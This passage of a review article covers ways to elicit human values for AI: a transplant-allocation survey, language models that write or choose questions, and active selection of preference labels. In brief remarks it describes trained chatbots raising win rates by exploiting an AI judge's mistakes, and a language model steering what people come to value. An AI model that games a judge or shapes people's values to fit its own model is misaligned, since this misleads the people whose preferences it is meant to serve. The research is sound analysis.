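|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 5–22 | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
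| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0–1,000 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Total score | | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The optimised policy achieved 0.95 of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 0.66 for current practice. These ratios depend on where each scale starts. If the survival scale started at 80% instead of 50%, with each percentage point worth the same as before, every policy would score 0.168 points lower. The ratios would then be 0.92 and 0.47, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

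The share of the possible improvement that a policy achieves doesn't depend on the starting points. The optimised policy closes 84% of the gap between current practice and perfect foresight. A much simpler policy, which gives each heart to the patient with the highest predicted gain in life years, closes 77% without using the survey. Extra life years account for about nine tenths of the optimised policy's advantage over current practice. The survey had more effect on who receives the hearts, since the optimised policy gives up 0.11 life years per heart to raise the transplant rate in distressed communities by more than five percentage points.

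The score can't show whether the policy matches what people want, because it is calculated with the same weights the researchers used to train the policy. If the survey had got everyone's values wrong, the policy could still have scored 0.95. Researchers could test the policy more directly by showing people the unlabelled results of two policies and asking which they prefer. The optimised policy would probably beat current practice easily, since it does better on everything except distance, but for the same reason the result would be only weak evidence that the weights are accurate.

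The table also suggests that the survey measured people's values more precisely than was necessary for this decision. Survival without a transplant has the second-highest weight, but it differs by only 0.3 percentage points between the four policies. In the sample question, by contrast, it was 53.5% for one option and 67.4% for the other. A few questions about life years, equity and distance might have been enough if the goal was only to choose among these four policies, not to prepare for future ones.

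The gain in life years is uncertain because it comes from a statistical model that predicts how long each patient would live with and without a particular heart. The two new policies use such predictions to choose patients, so they will tend to pick those whose benefit the model overestimates, which inflates the estimated gain. Current practice benefits less from these overestimates because it ranks patients by medical urgency, blood type, distance and waiting time.

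Another limitation is the small sample. Of the 26 respondents, 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. The published demographics don't show whether any were patients, donors' relatives or transplant doctors.

### When a language model helps to ask

Zilberstein and colleagues chose their six outcomes with clinical experts. Many uses of AI have no such list, but a language model can help to write one. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tried this early on with news articles, and *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) did so with moral dilemmas and films. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) used a language model to help people reflect on respectful behaviour and on how self-driving cars should act in accidents.

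| Study | People | Questions per person | Baseline | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues, news | About 40 per group | As many as fit in 5 minutes | Questions written by GPT-4 alone | Largest gain over time; not given as a percentage |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, dilemmas | 450 | 20 | Random dimensions | 8.1 points higher |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, films | 449 | 20 | Random dimensions | 6.8 points higher |
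| Blair and colleagues, respect | 21 | 4 examples and a dialogue | No reflection | 68%, against 59% |
| Blair and colleagues, cars | 9 | 6 examples and a dialogue | No reflection | 65%, against 53% |

Handa and colleagues cite the original work on ADO and choose questions the same way. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them by importance. The ranking sets the prior, which lets the weights of higher-ranked features vary more. An algorithm then compares pairs of options with two features each and picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns that pair into a question in plain English, with made-up articles as examples.

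After five minutes of questions, participants chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. The researchers measured how much the accuracy of predicting these choices had risen since the start and added this up over the session, so methods that learned quickly scored higher. With the same prediction method, questions chosen by information gain scored higher than comparisons that GPT-4 chose itself. This is the only trial in this section that tested the choice of questions on people. However, it had no group with random questions, and choosing between news articles is much less demanding than making a moral judgement.

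The wording of the questions also mattered. People gave much less useful answers when they saw the chosen pairs as bare lists of features and had to work out the meaning themselves. The most informative question in theory can yield little information if it confuses people.

Language models can also ask open-ended questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes a model that asks people to judge examples it has written, answer simple questions such as whether they enjoy articles about health, or reply in their own words. In the paper's preregistered experiments, the open-ended questions were more informative than prompts or examples that people wrote themselves, but they only matched existing methods on the moral reasoning task.

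Handa and colleagues found that GPT-4 made much better predictions after open-ended questions than after comparisons, but the Bayesian model with its own comparisons did better still. Some participants complained that the open-ended questions were repetitive, and one said that the chatbot seemed to have its own "agenda". Since then, *BED-LLM* (2025) and *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) have further developed the combination of language models and Bayesian methods and tested it on simulated users.

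### Letting people correct the model

Wojtowicz and colleagues addressed a common problem in training AI systems on human choices. The software that reads the text describes each option with 4,096 numbers, and 20 choices are too few to determine a weight for each number. They had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and group the reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition. They then estimated only ten weights per person, one for each dimension.

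Each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers predicted each one from the other 19. The ten named dimensions beat ten random ones by 8.1 percentage points on moral dilemmas and 6.8 points on films. Random dimensions are a weak baseline. A standard statistical technique that finds the ten directions in which the options vary most did about as well as the named dimensions on films and only somewhat worse on dilemmas. The named dimensions also have the advantage that people can read them.

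After each choice, participants in two groups saw what the model had inferred about them on three dimensions and could correct it. One group could only accept or remove each inference, while the other could also change its strength.

| Type of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

These changes are relative to a model that used the same ten dimensions without the corrections. In every case, people preferred the description of their tastes that included their corrections, even when they could only accept or remove inferences about films, which didn't improve the predictions. People's approval of an AI system's summary of their values is therefore poor evidence that the summary is accurate.

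The corrections helped most after the first few choices, and less as choices accumulated. Adaptive questions also save the most effort early on, so the benefits of the two might partly overlap. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave adaptive questions to future work. Their participants saw a mix of similar and contrasting pairs, regardless of their earlier answers.

The corrections may also have changed the choices. Someone who has just read that she values privacy might pay more attention to privacy in the next dilemma. Because the held-out choices came from the same session, this shift would make them easier to predict even if the model had learned nothing about her earlier values.

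### Helping people think

Blair and colleagues encouraged that kind of change. Participants in their first study watched short scenes in which a character moved around a grid of orchards, picking up apples and rubbish, and explained whether it had behaved respectfully. The researchers used a language model to guess which features participants were basing their judgments on and to suggest others, such as whether the character helped to clear up. Participants said whether these features mattered, and could then revise their first answers. Finally, they answered a question about the scene that the system could classify with the least confidence. The second study used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, with different victims in each case.

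A language model then used the whole conversation to judge 20 new scenes or dilemmas. It outperformed a model built without the reflective part by nine percentage points for respect (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 points for cars (4 to 27). The respect study used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates for respectful and disrespectful scenes, so guessing would score 50%.

It isn't clear whether reflection improved the measurement of participants' values or changed the values themselves. An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), describes the baseline as a model that used only what the same people had said before they reflected. They labelled the test scenes after reflecting. If the conversation changed someone's idea of respect, the baseline was built from her old view but tested against her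 new one. In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had changed their definition. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need another group that labelled the test scenes without reflecting first.

If the suggestions changed people's views by reminding them of something they cared about, a system that follows their later views serves them better. But the alternatives came from the language model, so it had some influence over what people ended up valuing.

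Reflection also took time that participants could have spent answering more questions. In the car study, the dialogue lasted 18 minutes on average and gave 65% accuracy. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's plain choices reached 79%, and 30 choices took about seven minutes at the speed people worked. In the orchard study, the dialogue took 16 minutes, twice as long as 30 labels, but gave 68% accuracy compared with 59% from the labels. This difference is probably due to the network's inputs. In the car study, the network received a description of each dilemma that already contained the kinds of facts people used to decide. In the orchard study, it received only a map of the grid and had to learn from the labels what respect might involve. Reflection seems most useful when nobody has yet identified which features matter.

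Researchers can also influence how people answer so that the answers fit the model better. In one experiment, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the wording of the question, to match the rule the learning algorithm assumed people were following. The algorithm learned near-optimal behaviour more often from those answers than from answers to a neutral question. This reduces misspecification when the task is clear and has a correct solution. With values, a question worded to suit the model might simply lead people to report the values the model can represent.

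### Who gives up

At least 48 people began the heart-transplant survey, and 22 of them quit, after 8.3 questions on average (standard deviation 11.2). Many must therefore have left almost immediately, while a few continued much longer. Each question contains 12 figures to weigh, so someone who finished a survey of average length, including the ten held-out questions, had read about 600 figures.

Zilberstein and colleagues excluded people who quit the survey, which could affect the result more than the small number who finished. The average weight on life years was 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.03. If those who quit would have given life years a weight 0.2 lower on average, including them would lower the result by 0.09, about three times the standard error. People may well quit because they dislike trading lives against fairness, in which case the survey would underrepresent people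 with that view.

The other trials were shorter, but their designs don't show which method people would find easiest to finish. Participants in the news study rated the mental effort about the same for every method. Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed data only from people who completed the procedure, which took a median of 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films.

A shorter survey could estimate the group average more accurately, even though it measures each person less well. Suppose all 48 people had answered a few questions each, and the estimate of each person's weight on life years was typically off by 0.1 in either direction. The standard error of the group average would then be about 0.028, slightly smaller than the 0.033 from 26 people measured perfectly. The average would also include the people who found 40 questions too many.

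## Tests on recorded preference data and simulated users

Recruiting people to test every new method is slow and expensive. Most research on choosing questions for language models therefore uses comparisons that people have already made, or a program that simulates the respondent.

### Revealing hidden labels

A common test starts with a dataset in which annotators compared two chatbot responses to the same prompt and marked the better one. Researchers hide these marks, called *labels*, and let an algorithm choose which ones to reveal, one batch at a time. The algorithm updates its estimates after each batch before choosing the next. Once it has revealed a set number of labels, say 1,000, the researchers train one reward model on them and another on 1,000 random labels. They then check which model better predicts labels that neither was trained on.

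The labels usually come from many annotators, but the model is fitted as if they all came from one person. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026), for example, assumes that a single set of weights determines each response's chance of being preferred. If 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, the model will describe one annotator who slightly prefers short answers and is often inconsistent. More labels would make that description more precise without making it fit any of the annotators.

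The algorithm also has to choose from the pairs in the dataset instead of generating its own questions. Most pairs have only one label, so it can't average out the noise by collecting more labels for the same pair.

The labels are also the same whatever order the algorithm reveals them in. Like the replayed survey of De Peuter and colleagues, this test is better evidence than a simulation because real people made the choices, but it can't detect fatigue, changes of mind or strategic answers.

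### A plan made before the first answer

Some methods choose informative questions without adapting to the answers. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, use the D-optimal rule to decide in advance how often to ask each question. They prove that this plan also minimises the greatest uncertainty about any list of answers. With d features, the plan needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, however many are available, so 666 are enough for 36 features.

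Tests of the plan used 2,000 questions from each of two datasets. For Nectar, which has several chatbot answers per question, a simulated annotator ranked five answers at a time. The plan needed 150 rankings to reach the accuracy that the best alternative reached with 500. On a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which has two answers per question, the plan did as well with 300 comparisons as the closest alternatives, including random choice, did with 1,000.

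Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a choice model to the recorded labels, then tested the algorithm only on new labels generated by that model. The algorithm fitted a model of the same form, with the same features, so there was no misspecification. The 36 features for the Anthropic data came from compressing each question and answer to six numbers, and the simulated annotators' preferences depended only on those features. Real annotators might respond to a factual error or a rude phrase that this compression loses.

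The researchers also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit when there were two answers per question. The savings came from calculating in advance which questions were informative, as with the fixed designs of Valentin and colleagues.

### Learning someone's taste in images

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to learning which images a person likes. Each question shows four images, and the person picks the best. The computer builds each image's prompt in six steps, adding details such as style and lighting, and asks for a choice after every step. The unknowns are the weights on 768 numbers that describe each prompt.

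Comparing every possible set of prompts would be impractical, because even 800 options at each of six steps would give about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ prompts. The researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, instead optimise the probability of using each word or phrase at each step. With 5,000 phrases, six steps and four prompt generators, there are at most 120,000 probabilities to optimise.

The objective is to make the four options differ as much as possible on the features that matter for predicting preferences. In the simplest case, there is one feature, such as warm colours, and each option has it with probability p. The information is then proportional to:

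p − p²

This curve has a single peak, at p = 0.5. With many features, the objective is still a linear term in the probabilities minus a squared term, and a mixture of two permitted plans is always permitted. The problem is therefore *convex*, so an algorithm that keeps improving the plan can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

This works because Schacht and colleagues assume that the person is equally likely to pick any of the four images. Without that assumption, the information would depend on the weights the survey is meant to measure. But the assumption also means the plan ignores which choices a particular person would find easy. They suggest an adaptive version that would use the estimated weights after each batch of answers, but report no results for it.

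The first tests used simulated people whose preferences were weighted sums of the same 768 numbers, and the method learned faster from questions it selected than from random ones. In a harder test, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received a description of one of ten styles and chose the image that matched it best. After 300 choices per style, the fitted weights correctly predicted 60.4% of further choices, compared with 51.1% when the questions were random and 25% for guessing.

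The gain varied widely between styles. Accuracy was 28 points higher than with random questions for cyberpunk, but 23 points lower for forests, and also lower for landscapes and noir. If we treat the ten styles as a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about −3 to 21 points. The researchers also seem to have tested each model on questions chosen by the same method as its training questions. Planned questions offer more varied images, so their answers may simply have been easier to predict.

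### Selecting comparisons while a chatbot learns

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a chatbot to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, without using a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes a version that requests a label only when the model has low confidence about which response people would prefer, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. *CoAct* (2026) also combines outside labels with the model's own. Using the model's predictions saves labels, but if the model is confident and wrong about a pair, the method may never request a label for that pair, and training may reinforce the mistake.

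Researchers disagree about which pairs of responses are most useful to ask about. Zhao and Jun argue for near-ties, since their goal is to predict the winner of every pair. Suppose the estimated lead is 3 points, give or take 2, in one pair and 0.2 points, give or take 0.5, in another. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty would select the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun would select the second, whose winner is still in doubt. They report better results than existing methods on both recorded and synthetic data.

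But near-ties take many labels to settle, as they did for binary search. If the true lead is 0.2 on the logistic scale, identifying the winner would take about 380 labels, unless answers about other pairs help.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead supports choosing pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. Earlier methods chose pairs of strong responses, and models trained on those pairs did worse than models trained on random pairs. Pairs with a large gap worked better, probably because their labels are less noisy and show the model a clearer difference. The best selection method also depended on what the data was for. One method produced the best data for training a chatbot directly but did worse than random selection for training a reward model.

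Active selection can help when answers are objectively right or wrong. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), models that check each step of a chain of reasoning did significantly better when trained on 256,000 selected examples than on 256,000 random ones from a pool of over a million. Comparisons about values usually don't have an objectively correct answer.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest null result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Each model wrote new responses throughout training, so there were no recorded labels and other AI models judged the pairs of responses. The active method picked prompts for which the model's responses were most unpredictable, then pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. It had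 no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because a modern model already knows a lot and its responses are varied enough to learn from. They tested only one selection rule, on fairly small models, so other rules or larger models might give different results.

Active selection sometimes prevented a model from getting worse. When the small model Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless, random selection lowered its average accuracy on standard tests by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges, because some training runs failed badly. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. But a high win rate didn't always mean a better model. Trained models could win more than 90% of comparisons with their earlier versions under the weakest judge while losing more than 10 points on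 standard tests. A method that reaches a high win rate with fewer labels might therefore only be exploiting the judge's mistakes faster.

### Language models that ask and answer

All these methods choose from existing options. *BED-LLM* instead uses a language model to write the questions and predict the answers, so it doesn't need a list of features or a utility formula. Its main test is the game 20 Questions, where a player tries to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions.

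The language model first lists about 15 things that would fit the answers so far, such as Barack Obama or Elvis Presley, and gives them equal probability. It then proposes 15 questions. For each question and each possible target, the program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no". It uses these to calculate expected information gain with the usual formula, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions for the individual targets.

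The paper illustrates this with made-up values for someone who is trying to identify a man born in the 20th century:

| Question | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy for each target | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

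The question about metal has an unpredictable answer, but the answer would still be unpredictable if the player knew who the man was.

The calculation depends on a list of targets that fit the earlier answers, and language models are bad at producing one. After learning that the target was male, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The program therefore estimates how likely each earlier answer would be if a given target were correct, and removes the target if any of these probabilities is below 20%. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target with different versions of the method.

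| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asks questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Full method without removing inconsistent targets | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Choose the question that splits the targets most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

For animals, most of the improvement over simply asking came from keeping a consistent list and splitting it evenly. The full information formula made more of a difference for celebrities and things.

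A second test is closer to value elicitation. A language model turned the ratings of 200 real film viewers into short descriptions of their tastes. Another model, playing each viewer, answered five multiple-choice questions and then scored ten recommended films. The full method got higher scores than simply asking, although the improvement was smaller than in 20 Questions. The viewers themselves did not rate the recommendations. A harder test would have been to hold back some of each viewer's ratings and check whether the method predicted them.

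The method chose questions to distinguish between as few as five possible taste profiles at a time. If a person's real taste isn't close to any of them, the questions will distinguish between profiles that are all wrong. This is a form of misspecification, and it would affect people with unusual values most.

### Why simulated respondents flatter the method

Simulated respondents often follow the same assumptions that the computer uses to choose its questions, as in the DOSE simulations. Suppose two taste profiles are equally likely, and the computer's model gives a person with the first a 95% chance of answering "yes" and a person with the second a 95% chance of answering "no". The computer calculates that the answer will provide an average of 0.71 bits of information about which profile the person has, and a respondent simulated with the same probabilities will provide that much on average.

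If real people give the expected answer only 75% of the time, the question provides just 0.19 bits of information, even to someone who knows the right probabilities. The computer uses the wrong probabilities, so after one answer it will assign 95% probability to a profile and be wrong 25% of the time, instead of the 5% that its estimate implies.

*BED-LLM* addressed part of this problem by using one language model to ask the questions and a different one to answer them. The advantage persisted, and in the film test it was clearest when the two models came from different families. This is good evidence that the method doesn't need a respondent identical to its own model. However, language models learn from much of the same text and may share assumptions about what a fan of slow dramas would say. A simulated viewer also answers from a written description of its tastes, whereas a real person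 may not have decided what she thinks.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to ask informative questions, so that it no longer has to calculate how much information each candidate question would provide during the conversation. During training, the model earns a reward for asking questions with a high expected information gain and for identifying the target. A larger model answers the questions.

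With 7 billion parameters, the trained model succeeded more than twice as often as the original model. With 14 billion, it improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained model was 25 to 36 times faster than the researchers' own version of BED-LLM and beat it in two of four tests. That version did worse than simply asking in one test, although the original BED-LLM paper reported no such result for any model tested. The two papers used different language models, so this may not be a failed replication, but it suggests the gains depend on the model or on details of the program.

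The trained skill transferred only weakly to simulated medical consultations, where accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one. Both 20 Questions and medical diagnosis involve finding a fixed fact, rather than an opinion that someone is still forming.

### Labels, questions, minutes and computing time

Researchers use "efficiency" to mean several different things:

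| Study | Source of the answers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Choice model fitted to recorded labels | Labels | 150 rankings instead of 500; 300 comparisons instead of 1,000 |
| Schacht and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | Accuracy after 300 choices | 60.4%, against 51.1% |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Quality for the same number of labels | No consistent gain; about 20 times the computing time |
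| *BED-LLM* | Language models | Success within 20 questions | 93%, against 45% (GPT-4o, animals) |
| Hartmann and colleagues | A larger language model | Computing time | 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM |

Whether saving labels is worthwhile depends on how long they take to collect. If an expert needs five minutes for each label, saving 350 of them saves 29 hours. The ten minutes that Schacht and colleagues need to plan their questions on one graphics processor would be trivial by comparison. When another AI model provides the labels, as in the DPO experiments, each one takes little time, so a method that takes 20 times as long would have to save a great many of them to be worthwhile.

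With the language model Qwen2.5-72B, *BED-LLM* took 2 hours and 29 minutes to play 100 games, compared with 26 minutes for simply asking. If the games ran one after another, that is 89 seconds per game instead of 16. People might accept the extra wait of a minute or so in a survey about transplant policy but find it annoying in a film recommender.

None of the five studies in the table measured how long people would need to answer the chosen questions. Ranking five answers takes more work than comparing two, and a near-tie can take longer than an easy choice, so a method that needs a third as many labels saves no time if each label takes three times as long.
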